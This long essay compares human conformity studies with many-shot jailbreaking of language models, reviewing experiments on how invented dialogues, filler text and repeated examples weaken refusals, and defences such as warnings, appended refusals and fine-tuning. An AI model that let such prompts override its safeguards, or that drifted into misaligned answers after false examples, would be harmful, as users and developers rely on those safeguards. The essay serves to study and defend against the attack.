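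People were much worse at discounting repetition in news articles. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 participants read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, plus one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, but the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the economy would keep improving.

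Compared with one article on each side, four different experts raised confidence by 15 points, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. Participants had noticed the repetition, since they could identify the experts' names afterwards. The difference was also small, at one point, when the articles were replaced with student essays, whose writers couldn't have checked the claims. Asking about the sources before the confidence rating made little difference on average, though a slight discount for repetition may have appeared once the researchers excluded the most extreme ratings.

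In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles with a shared one. Yousif and colleagues report that even these participants fell for the illusion, but their figures are less clear. Separate sources raised this group's confidence by 20 points, and a shared source raised it by 14. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each condition, the test could easily have missed a real one.

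The illusion mostly disappeared when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness quoted in four articles raised it by only 4. It is easy to see that four reports of one sighting are not four sightings. With an economic forecast, a reader might reasonably suppose that four journalists chose the same expert because she was the best one. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021) similarly finds evidence of the illusion when it is unclear whether the original sources are independent.

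People can therefore discount copied evidence, but they don't do it reliably, even when they recognise the copying. Many of Asch's participants suspected that the rest of the group was just following the first man, but they went along anyway.

A many-shot prompt resembles the four articles that cite one expert, because its dialogues are worded differently but all come from the same source. A model that treated the dialogues as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about acceptable behaviour would be making a mistake that people also make. But the model might instead be using them to infer what the prompt's author wants. A hundred consistent examples are more informative about that than one, even though the same person supplied them all.

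### Varied and narrow examples

Besides discounting copies, an ideal observer would ignore examples that have no bearing on the question. Anthropic tested whether Claude 2.0 does this by asking it to answer requests involving deception after examples on other subjects. The attack worked about as well with examples from every harmful category except deception as it did with examples of deception, but it failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category. The researchers found the same pattern for most of the other categories they tried.

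One would expect this from an observer trying to work out what kind of assistant the dialogues show. Suppose the assistant either answers everything or breaks only the rules about discrimination. Both kinds would give a hundred discriminatory answers equally readily, so those answers can't show which kind it is. A few answers about violence or illegal goods would rule out the second kind, so varied examples are better evidence of how the assistant would respond on a new subject.

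Matching similar text could produce the same result without any such inference. A wider range of examples is more likely to include some that resemble the new request, and attention heads that match similar passages could attend to these. To separate the explanations, researchers could hold the closest example's similarity to the request constant and vary only how many other subjects the prompt covers. If extra subjects still helped, similarity to the closest example couldn't be the reason.

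Neither explanation involves checking where the examples came from. Claude 2.0 responded to the variety of topics in the dialogues, but a single model had written both the varied and the narrow sets. The result therefore shows some sensitivity to relevance, but it doesn't show sensitivity to whether the sources are independent.

### Filler in place of examples

Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics, or even for harmful content. They filled prompts with different kinds of text, then asked 50 harmful questions that models had refused without examples. Some prompts contained varied harmful dialogues, while others contained harmless dialogues, a single dialogue repeated hundreds of times, or "lorem ipsum", a scrambled Latin placeholder text.

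In all the tests with filler, the prompt opened with an instruction that itself invited misbehaviour. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered with this instruction alone, and after about 128,000 tokens of each kind of text:

| Model | Instruction alone | Varied harmful dialogues | Varied harmless dialogues | One harmful dialogue repeated | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
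| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 79% | 95% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the prompt matters most and its content matters little. Llama 3.1 70B fits this conclusion best, since placeholder text affected it at least as much as harmful dialogues did. Qwen 2.5 7B does not fit it, since it answered most of the questions after varied dialogues, harmful or harmless, but few after repetition or placeholder text. The other four models mostly resisted at this length. Qwen 2.5 14B answered fewer questions after every kind of text than with the instruction alone, perhaps because so much text weakened the instruction's influence.

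The two most affected models also responded differently to repetition. For Qwen 2.5 7B, hundreds of copies of one harmful dialogue had no more effect than a single copy, as would be true for an ideal observer. The model answered 16% of the questions after one copy and 4% after 512. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to barely discount the copies, although its results varied widely between runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved more like Qwen, answering 31% of the questions after 512 varied harmful dialogues and about 1% after 512 copies of one.

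A model could discount repeated examples without assessing whether they are independent. If an attention head averages what it reads from the examples, as in Anthropic's simplified model, the average of identical examples is the same however many there are, so repetition would add nothing.

Qwen 2.5 7B was much worse at ignoring irrelevant examples. Harmless dialogues affected it nearly as much as harmful ones, even though seeing an assistant answer harmless questions is no reason to think it should answer harmful ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. If so, the model would still be learning from the examples, but it would be learning to answer questions rather than learning that breaking the rules is acceptable.

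### Why the two studies disagree

Anthropic and Kim and colleagues tested different models, and some of the disagreement between their results may come from safety training. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version before it was trained as an assistant, harmful dialogues affected it more than harmless ones, as one would expect if it was learning from the examples. The order was reversed in the finished assistant. At shorter lengths, it answered at most 10% of the questions after harmful dialogues but up to 40% after dialogues made of placeholder text. The training may have helped the model resist harmful examples without protecting it from the effects of other text.

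The examples also came from different sources. Anthropic had a model write new ones, while Kim and colleagues took most of theirs from public collections. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may depend on harmful content that is new to the model. If developers had used the public collections in safety training, the models might have resisted those dialogues unusually easily.

The filler results are harder to interpret because the opening instruction told the model to break its rules. The filler may only have made the model more likely to obey that instruction. Kim and colleagues also tested varied harmful dialogues with a neutral instruction that described a helpful chatbot. No model answered more than 10% of the questions until the prompt passed about 64,000 tokens. At about 128,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 92% and Llama 3.1 70B answered 78%. Qwen 2.5 14B answered 22%, and the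 other three answered 4% or fewer.

Those prompts were nearly twice as long as Anthropic's longest, which had almost 70,000 tokens. Claude 2.0 could therefore have been learning from examples at lengths where it still handled text normally, while some of the later models failed near the limit of what they could process. Behaviour can change abruptly even when evidence accumulates gradually, so a sudden rise doesn't prove such a failure. But the number of examples alone can't explain the rise. With the instruction that invited misbehaviour, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 4% of the questions after 128 harmful dialogues that filled a quarter of the maximum length, and 92% after 128 longer ones that filled all of it. The longer dialogues also each contained more harmful text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

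Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each answer safe or unsafe, and told it to judge mainly by whether the model had refused. A model that could no longer follow a very long prompt might stop refusing but still write nothing useful. To find out whether safety fails before other abilities do, researchers would also have to score the quality of the answers and test the same models on harmless tasks with equally long prompts. All these models were available by 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how often 2026 models would fail.

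### Two effects in one prompt

Where placeholder text weakens refusals, neither social proof nor learning from examples can explain the effect, because the text shows nobody doing anything and contains no example of compliance to copy. The cause must be something else, such as a general loss of safety behaviour in long prompts. The closest human comparison would be fatigue or distraction.

A long many-shot prompt may work through both this loss and learning from the examples, in proportions that differ between models. The examples' content clearly mattered for Claude 2.0, but for Llama 3.1 70B near the maximum length, placeholder text alone could account for the whole effect.

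Negative log-likelihood may also mix the two effects. Kim and colleagues point out that it tends to fall as a text gets longer, whatever the text is about. In their tests of Llama 3.1 8B, it fell steadily for harmful answers while the model kept refusing almost every request. Part of the steady fall that Anthropic measured could therefore be due to length. The comparison between varied and narrow examples avoids this problem because Anthropic counted harmful answers directly.

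Researchers could use placeholder text of the same length as a control for the examples, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. If every prompt started with a neutral instruction, any additional compliance after real examples would be due to their content. To test whether a model discounts a shared source, researchers could keep the dialogues identical and change only a sentence that attributes them either to one author or to hundreds of unconnected assistants. An ideal observer would respond much less to the single author, unlike many of the people who read about Japan's economy.

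## Does adding more examples have the same effect on people and models?

An observer who notices that the tenth person to agree is only copying the other nine should give that person little extra weight. The point at which more examples stop adding influence is therefore another clue to how people and models treat them. In Asch's classroom, influence stopped growing after about three people, while many-shot prompts kept becoming more effective as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. But some of this contrast comes from what the researchers measured.

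### The size of a human majority

In one series of experiments, Asch varied the size of the unanimous majority from one person to 15. Participants gave the following shares of wrong answers:

| Opponents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

In Asch's experiments, a single opponent hardly swayed anyone. The second and third made a large difference, and further opponents added almost nothing. According to *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005), Asch thought three people who agree already look like a fair sample of what anyone would see, so more people only confirm it.

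The exact figures are less certain than they appear in the table, because Asch's reports differ on which majority sizes he tested. Bond points out that a 1951 version includes a majority of eight, with 50 participants, and one of 16. A 1952 reprint changes the 16 to "10–15", and the 1955 article has results for majorities of seven and nine but none for eight.

Bibb Latané's social impact theory predicts a different curve. It holds that other people's influence depends on their strength (such as status or ability), their closeness in space or time, and their number. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, express the effect of number as

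impact = s·N^t

where *N* is the number of people exerting influence, *s* is the impact of one person, and *t* is an exponent below 1. With *t* = 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one, and 16 have four times the impact. Each newcomer adds less than the last, much as one more lamp makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one.

Two sets of results fit the formula well. In the first, by Harold Gerard and colleagues, high school students faced up to seven confederates. Conformity grew roughly as the square root of the majority's size, from 14% with one confederate. In the second, 1,008 people on a university campus answered questions about local newspapers by signing under "Yes" or "No" on sheets that already had up to 12 signatures in one column. A single signature swayed 20% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other column, and conformity grew roughly as the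 cube root of the number of signatures.

Asch's results are harder to fit to the theory, which predicts that the first person always has the most impact. Latané and Wolf suggest that his students trusted their eyes so much that the first two opponents only weakened their resistance. Later analyses also overlooked a flaw in Gerard's experiment. Bond notes that the boys all faced even-numbered majorities and the girls odd-numbered ones, so the effect of majority size is mixed up with any difference between the sexes.

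Jennifer Campbell and Patricia Fairey proposed in 1989 that the curve relating conformity to group size depends on why people conform. If they want information, the first person should matter most, since later ones largely repeat what the first has revealed. If they want to avoid disapproval, the second and third should matter more, because people are less used to disagreeing with three people than with one. Researchers could then infer the motive from the shape of the curve.

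Bond examined how the effect of majority size varied across 125 experiments that used Asch's line task. When participants answered publicly and face to face, conformity rose only slightly as the majority grew: ten more opponents would add about half a standard deviation. When they answered privately in separate booths, the rise was about one and a half times as steep. In four experiments where participants answered privately with the majority in the room, conformity fell as the majority grew. A large group agreeing on a wrong answer may have made participants suspicious, but four experiments are too few to establish that.

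For majorities of two or more, none of the proposed curves fitted significantly better than a straight line. Most of the bend in the curve comes from including people who faced one opponent or none. The evidence also covers a narrow range of majority sizes, since only Asch had used this task with a majority larger than nine.

### Crowds on the street

Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz tested a wider range of group sizes in 1969. They had between one and 15 actors stop on a New York pavement and stare up at a sixth-floor window. When one actor did this, 42% of passers-by looked up and 4% stopped. With 15 actors, 86% looked up and 40% stopped.

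The same increase in the crowd therefore doubled the rate of looking up and multiplied the rate of stopping by ten. Fitting social impact theory's formula to just these end points gives a *t* of about 0.26 for looking up and 0.85 for stopping. Looking up takes almost no effort, and so many people did it for a single actor that the rate had little room to grow. The curve therefore depends on which behaviour the researcher counts, even with the same people on the same pavement.

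Four decades later, Gallup, Hale and colleagues returned to the question in *Visual attention and the acquisition of information in human crowds*, using software to track 3,325 pedestrians across two studies. In the first, an average of 27% followed the actors' gaze, according to National Geographic's *What are you looking at?* More passers-by looked up when more actors did, but the effect levelled off for larger groups. The researchers found no crowd size beyond which attention would spread through the street by itself.

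### Repeated reports of wrongdoing

Lines and windows have no moral content, but a many-shot prompt shows one improper act after another. A closer human comparison is the moral repetition effect, in which people judge a wrong less harshly if they have read about it before. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, published in 2022, Daniel Effron found that people rated business misconduct, everyday wrongs and the sharing of fake news as less unethical when they had already seen the same descriptions.

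In 2023, Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron tested this outside the laboratory by sending 607 American adults text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days, participants judged the wrongdoing they had already read about less severely than new examples, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. In a 2021 study of belief, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter raised belief the most, with smaller and smaller gains after that. If moral judgments change in the same way, most of the softening happens in the early repetitions.

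Some evidence suggests that conduct changes too. In experiments that Effron and Medha Raj published in 2020, people who had already seen a fake headline thought it less unethical to share, even when they didn't believe it. They were also more likely to share repeated headlines than new ones. But sharing a fake headline is a mild offence, and the participants were passing on the item they had seen rather than committing a new wrong of the same kind.

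The moral repetition effect seems to depend on emotion and may have little to do with social proof. Participants felt less upset each time they read about the same wrongdoing, and the effect disappeared when Effron told them to judge by reason rather than feeling. He found only mixed support for the idea that repetition makes an act seem more common. Repeating an example can therefore weaken a person's objections even though it doesn't show that more people are doing wrong.

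Many-shot prompts usually contain different dialogues rather than copies of one. The nearest equivalent to repeated exposure in people is a test by Kim and colleagues, in which repeating a single dialogue strongly affected Llama 3.1 70B but hardly affected Qwen 2.5 7B. Nobody has shown that a fading emotional reaction, or anything similar, explains the difference between the two models.

### Reported majorities and invented dialogues

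A model's response also depends on how the prompt presents the behaviour of other people or assistants. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's fill-in-the-blank test, when one other participant chose a word the model had often written itself, the model's rate of choosing that word rose by an average of 22 percentage points. With ten participants, it rose by 49 points. Most of that increase came with the first five participants, and the next five changed the average by less than three points. Ten participants influenced GPT-6 Sol less than five did on every type of question where it conformed at all.

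This looks much like the human results, though it is closer to the campus signatures than to Asch's line experiments, since the first participant alone produced nearly half the effect of ten. By contrast, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers about deception was still rising as the number of invented dialogues in the prompt went from 128 to 205. Going by the published figures, models' response to a reported majority is more like people's response to one than like models' response to a many-shot prompt.

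But the two experiments used models released about three years apart, and the fill-in-the-blank test didn't include majorities in the hundreds. The average effect can also level off because a model has already switched to the majority's word on some sentences and won't switch on others. The examples differ in content too. Ten participants all give the same word for the same blank, so the tenth only makes the majority larger, while the hundredth dialogue contains a new request and answer, which can show that the assistant's willingness to comply extends further than the first 99 revealed.

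### The same process in different measures

Latané's formula and the many-shot curve are both power laws, but they describe different quantities. Impact in Latané's formula grows with the number of people and has no upper limit, while the many-shot curve shows a negative log-likelihood falling towards a lower limit. Conformity experiments usually report a third quantity, the share of people or answers that follow the majority, which can't exceed 100%.

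The same process can look quite different in these measures. Suppose that *N* examples add 2√*N* to the log odds of a behaviour. This is a version of Bigelow and colleagues' formula with invented numbers. The table applies it to one behaviour that is very unlikely at first and another that starts at a probability of 50%.

| Examples | Probability of the unlikely behaviour | Its negative log-likelihood | Probability of the likely behaviour |
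|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 6.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.0 | 88% |
| 4 | 12% | 2.1 | 98% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.7 | 99.8% |
| 16 | 88% | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

As examples are added, the probability of the unlikely behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Its negative log-likelihood falls most with the first example. The probability of the likely behaviour also changes most with the first example, as social impact theory predicts, although the evidence is the same for both behaviours.

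The starting point could therefore explain why Asch's curve had a slow start and the signature curve didn't. People answering alone almost never choose a wrong line, but either answer to the newspaper question is respectable. Bigelow and colleagues saw a similar contrast in models. Traits that training discourages followed an S-shaped curve, while some traits the models already leaned towards, such as an interest in science, rose more sharply or levelled off sooner.

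When the starting point is lower, a model also needs more examples, which may partly explain why many-shot attacks take hundreds. Bigelow and colleagues chose their personas partly because models learn them fast enough to show the whole curve, including the final plateau, within 128 examples.

Converting Asch's figures to odds also changes their pattern. The odds of a wrong answer were below 1 to 99 with no opponents, about 1 to 27 with one, 1 to 6 with two and 1 to 2 with three. Each of the first three opponents multiplied the odds by roughly three or four, so the slow start disappears. The fourth multiplied them by only about 1.2, so the conversion doesn't explain why the effect suddenly almost stops growing after three opponents.

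Conformity in Asch's experiments may have leveled off because participants differed. About a quarter of those in his main experiment never yielded. If some people give in to three opponents and others would hold out against any number, the average levels off at the share who can be swayed. A curve drawn from one model's answers can't level off because of differences between participants, but it may level off because it is harder to get the model to comply with some requests than others.

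### Number or proportion?

All these majorities were unanimous, and every example in a standard many-shot prompt likewise shows the assistant complying. Claude 2.0 still complied more often as the number of examples grew, so it can't have been responding only to the proportion that showed compliance. People weren't responding only to proportion either, since three unanimous opponents swayed Asch's participants far more than one did.

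Brian Mullen's theory, published in 1983, explains the effect of number as one of proportion by including the person under pressure. Someone facing *N* others belongs to a group of *N* + 1, so the others' share is

N/(N + 1)

When one person faces a single opponent, opponents make up half of the group. Their share rises to three quarters with three opponents and 91% with ten, but going from ten to 100 adds only eight percentage points. Mullen thought that being more outnumbered makes people more self-conscious, and so more careful to match the standard around them.

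The averaging model of attention has a formula of the same form, but the language model's default behaviour may carry as much weight as many examples instead of one. If it carries the weight of 50, the examples' share reaches three quarters after 150 dialogues rather than three. The same curve, on different scales, could therefore describe both an effect that levels off after three people and one that keeps growing through hundreds of dialogues. The processes would still differ, because Mullen's formula describes self-consciousness and the attention formula describes what an attention head reads.

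Researchers in cultural evolution study proportion more directly. They call learning "conformist" when people copy a majority more often than its share alone would suggest. If 60% of a group do something, a person who copies one member at random will do it 60% of the time, but a conformist learner will do it more often than that. One simple formula for the chance of adopting a behaviour with share *p* is

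p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

which gives 69% when the share is 60%, and 99% when it is 90%. The curve is S-shaped, with its midpoint at a share of one half. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Muthukrishna, Thomas Morgan and Joseph Henrich found this bias in people. It was stronger when they had more options, so earlier experiments with only two had probably underestimated it. This is a different S from Asch's, which shows the effect of adding people to a group that already agrees completely.

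The conformist formula doesn't explain the effect of incomplete agreement. When Asch gave participants one partner who answered truthfully, they made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. If people respond to number, removing one person from a majority of eight should hardly matter, and a conformist learner should still almost always follow a majority of seven eighths. Unanimity itself seems to account for much of the majority's influence.

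Afonin and colleagues ran a comparable test on models by mixing true answers with the false but harmless ones. The table shows how often two of the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Share of examples that were false | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 24.2% | 7.7% |

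In a prompt of fixed length, a higher share of false answers also means more of them, so these results can't separate the effect of proportion from that of number. Number does matter when all the answers are false. In such prompts, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking became more misaligned as the examples increased from two to 32. To test proportion, researchers could add eight true answers to a prompt with eight false ones, which shouldn't change a model's behavior if only the number of false answers matters.

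A model might also weigh the true answers against the false ones. Bigelow and colleagues assume in their formula that each example counts against whichever persona it doesn't fit, although their own prompts were unanimous. If they are right, doubling a prompt from 12 false and 4 true answers to 24 and 8 should strengthen the effect, because the surplus of false answers grows from 8 to 16. A model that responds only to the proportion of false answers should respond to both prompts alike.

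The results from mixing true and false examples don't quite fit the idea that the two simply cancel out. When three quarters of the examples were true, the evidence favoured a truthful assistant, but all four models tested still gave a few misaligned answers, compared with almost none when they saw no examples. The numbers are small, and the models may have inferred that the assistant is usually truthful but occasionally not.

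Gemini 3 Pro doesn't resemble a conformist learner either. With half the examples false, it showed only about 7% of the effect it showed when all were false, whereas a conformist learner would show half. It behaved more like Asch's participants when they had a partner, since making a quarter of the examples true cut its misaligned answers by two thirds. The same change made no clear difference in Grok 4.

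## Do the same countermeasures work on people and on models?

Mixing correct answers with wrong ones weakened the influence of Asch's majority, and it also reduced Gemini 3 Pro's misaligned answers. If human conformity and many-shot jailbreaking share a cause, whatever weakens one should tend to weaken the other. But a countermeasure can work on both even if their causes differ, just as closing a window keeps out both noise and cold. A large difference in how well it works is stronger evidence that the causes differ, provided researchers tested it the same way on people and models, which they have seldom done.

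### One dissenting voice

*LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that Asch's participants went along with the majority on about 32% of critical trials, but on only 5.5% when one confederate gave the right answer. Asch reported in 1955 that errors also fell, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's. When a confederate answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, participants' errors promptly rose to about the level of people who had never had such a partner. Peers who refused to obey had a similarly strong effect on Milgram's participants.

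Weighing the answers as independent evidence wouldn't produce such a large drop. If each person's answer multiplies the odds by four, as in the earlier example with experts, seven opponents multiply the odds against a participant's own answer by 16,384. If one of the seven sides with him instead, that answer cancels one of the other six, and the remaining five still multiply the odds against him by 1,024. A participant who began 99% sure of his answer should give it up in either case.

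The ally matters much more if the majority are only copying the first man to answer, as many of Asch's participants suspected. The majority's answers then count as one piece of evidence, and the ally's answer cancels it. The ally also matters more if people mainly dislike being the only one to disagree. In 1971 Vernon Allen and John Levine found that an ally with thick glasses and obviously poor eyesight still reduced conformity, though less than an ally who could see well. An ally therefore seems to help even when his answer provides little information.

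An ally reduces conformity less in language models than in people. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models on questions each had answered correctly alone. The table shows how often the models then switched to their peers' wrong answer.

| Peers in the prompt | General knowledge | Difficult science | Factual recall |
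|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A dissenter who gave the right answer cut the models' conformity by a third on general knowledge questions and by less on the others. In Asch's experiment, the reduction was more than four fifths. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made almost no difference on average, so these models apparently benefited from seeing the right answer rather than from the break in unanimity. However, Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong dissenter reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which conformed more to begin with.

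*LLMs Trust Their Own* reports no average benefit even from a correct ally. When one of seven peers gave the right answer, average conformity across 12 models went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference that could be chance. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when the allies approached a majority, so they seem to respond more to the number of peers on each side than to having an ally at all. A correct ally could even increase conformity when it was labeled as a member of another group. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time without such an ally and 21.4% of the time with one.

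In Weng and colleagues' experiments, a dissenter sharply reduced conformity in Llama 3 70B but raised it from 30.0% to 39.9% in Qwen 2 72B. The dissenter's record was also the opposite of the majority's. For example, when the majority had been right in earlier rounds and was now wrong, the dissenter had been wrong and was now right. Qwen may have been reacting to that record. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested leading 2026 models only against unanimous groups, so their results don't show whether a dissenter would help such models.

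### Refusals among the examples

In a many-shot prompt, an example in which the assistant refuses is the closest equivalent to a dissenter. Wei and colleagues found that adding a few refusals worked against short attacks. Anthropic tried the same defence on Claude 2.0 by placing 20 of the model's own refusals before the attack. When the attack contained 205 examples of compliance, this lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%.

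Accumulating evidence would explain both results. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with an exponent of 0.5, the evidence from 205 compliant examples is proportional to √205, or 14.3. If 20 refusals cancel 20 of those examples, the figure falls by only 5%, to √185, or 13.6. Against an attack with ten examples, five refusals would reduce the evidence by 29%, from √10 to √5. A defender could add more refusals to match a longer attack, but Anthropic considers a defence impractical if someone has to adjust it to the size of each attack.

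Asch's ally seems to have had a far larger effect than the refusals in Anthropic's prompts, but the two differed in timing. The ally made up roughly an eighth of the group and cut the odds of an error by almost nine tenths, while the refusals made up 9% of the examples and cut the odds of a harmful answer by a quarter. The ally kept dissenting to the end, whereas the assistant in Anthropic's prompts refused 20 times and then complied 205 times. It was more like the partner who joined the majority after six trials, whose early support didn't protect Asch's participants either. A fairer comparison would scatter the refusals among the compliant answers, as Afonin and colleagues did with true and false answers.

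The position of a refusal seems to matter. Chen and colleagues report that placing one example of a refusal after the attacker's final request substantially reduced the success of many-shot and related attacks on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without harming performance on ordinary tasks. If one refusal at the end can be more effective than 20 at the start, the model's behavior depends on more than how many times the assistant complied and refused.

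Chen and colleagues think examples act like a little training. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful answers because safety training has taught the model to respond to all sorts of harmful requests in much the same way, so an example of refusal pushes strongly in a single direction. But their formula adds this push to the effect of the harmful examples without regard to order, so it doesn't explain why the refusal should come last. The formula also describes the refusal as changing how the model represents the request. But models like Llama process text in order, so text placed after a request can affect the answer but not how the model first processes the request. A simpler explanation is that the latest example has the most influence.

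### Signs of approval and warnings

Schultz and colleagues used a different kind of countermeasure in San Marcos. Adding a smiling face to the cards largely removed the rise in electricity use among households below the average. Heavy users received a frowning face and still cut their use. The faces added a judgment, which is a simple injunctive norm, without changing the information about neighbours. Opower's letters also rated each household's efficiency, which might help explain why Allcott found no increase among the lightest users, though his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

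Anthropic's most effective defence against many-shot jailbreaking also left the examples in place, but added one warning before the prompt and another after it. The first said that the coming question might be an attempt to trick Claude 2.0 into going against its values, or might equally be harmless, and that the model should reflect before answering and was free to refuse. The second said to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles. With 205 examples, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low at every length tested.

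In both cases, a short statement about what is right cancelled most or all of the influence of what others did. The warning gives the model an instruction, reminds it of principles it already has, and casts doubt on the prompt. But it doesn't mention what anyone approves of, so it isn't an injunctive norm as Cialdini and colleagues define it. Unlike the warning, the electricity card gave households no reason to distrust the figure for their neighbours. Casting doubt on the prompt is closer to telling a hotel guest that the 75% figure may be false.

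Any of the three could account for the result. In Afonin and colleagues' experiments, a safety-first instruction lowered the rate of misaligned answers without casting doubt on the examples, so a plain instruction may be enough. Researchers could test the parts separately, using one prompt that only instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, another that only states that the dialogues are invented, and a third that only reports that most people disapprove of an assistant that gives such answers. If the third prompt worked as well as the first, that would be much better evidence of an injunctive norm.

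Position complicates this comparison too, since the refusals came only at the start of the prompt while one of the warnings came right before the answer. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, safety instructions at the start of a prompt and inserted passages from old books between the instructions and an attack. The instructions protected the model well when the attack followed closely, but less and less as the passages grew longer. Once the passages were long enough, the model resisted the attack less often than it did after passages of the same length with no instructions. Much of the success of Anthropic's warning might therefore come from its second half, the part right before the answer.

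This resembles the role of attention in focus theory. A visitor who reads a sign at the car park entrance may have forgotten it by the time he finds a handbill on his windscreen. But attention in a language model is only a calculation over tokens, so putting the reminder near the decision could work for both people and models, but for different reasons.

A warning could also make a model ignore examples it should follow. Anthropic didn't measure this effect, but Hussain and Nielbo measured a similar one in their tests of conformity. For each method of discouraging conformity, they recorded how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it gave up a wrong answer when they were right. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest earlier method, asking the model to reflect on its answer, made models 7.9 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer but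 15.3 points less likely to give up a wrong one. Other instructions had much the same effect, including one that Hussain and Nielbo wrote specifically to avoid it. The instructions made models less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling when the group was wrong.

Reasoning before answering was the one exception, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the models could often work out the answer on their own. There it raised the first figure by 7.2 points and the second by 9.6. Similarly, people conform less when the difference between the lines is easy to see. Having a way to check the answer without relying on the group helps both people and models.

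### Training a model to resist

Developers can also change the model itself. Ordinary safety training raised the starting point of the power-law curve but not its slope, so harmful answers became less likely with few examples in the prompt, but further examples raised their probability about as fast as before. Training aimed at the attack had the same result. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to give harmless answers after up to ten invented dialogues, then tested it with up to 30. In another, they used reinforcement learning to penalise harmful answers to prompts of the same kind. Anthropic notes that a high enough starting point may protect a model whose context window is limited. But an attacker can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks that lower the starting point.

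Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the curve, in Llama 3.1 8B, by combining two defences. The first strips the standard role tags from a user's message, so that an attacker has to mark the invented turns with made-up tags. The second is fine-tuning, or further training, on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks followed by a proper answer, half with standard tags and half with made-up ones. The rest were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

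The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's answers appropriate after 48 invented examples. The first column is for one of the three sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Harmful requests | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 4% |
| Stripping role tags | 99% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 98% | 99% |

Fine-tuning worked well on its own. On three of the four test sets, extra examples no longer made the inappropriate answer more likely. On the fourth, the set of harmful requests in the table, the likelihood still rose with more examples, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working on that set again at around 256 examples, which would need about four times the context window they used.

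The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. In one test, it did as well as the original model at working out, from examples alone, that it should label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. It also refused fewer innocent requests. But its style suffered a little, and judges usually preferred the original model's replies in long, friendly conversations. Anthropic had worried that it might be hard to block many-shot jailbreaking without damaging ordinary in-context learning. These results suggest that the two can be at least partly separated, even if they normally rely on the same mechanism.

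The two teams' results may differ because Anthropic tested its model on prompts up to three times as long as those it trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on between 8 and 65 examples and tested on no more than 48. Their model had therefore been trained on attacks as long as those in the tests. Ackerman and Panickssery themselves attribute their result to the training examples that used made-up tags, without which the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that stripping the tags worked partly because a small model has trouble following unfamiliar ones. In Anthropic's tests on a larger model, changing the tags did not weaken the attack.

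Another possible reason comes from the persona formula. If training only lowers the prior on the compliant persona, each new dialogue still counts as evidence for it. To flatten the curve, the model would have to learn that dialogues inside a user's message are not evidence of how it should behave. Training examples with made-up tags might teach this, because they place the whole invented conversation inside the user's turn.

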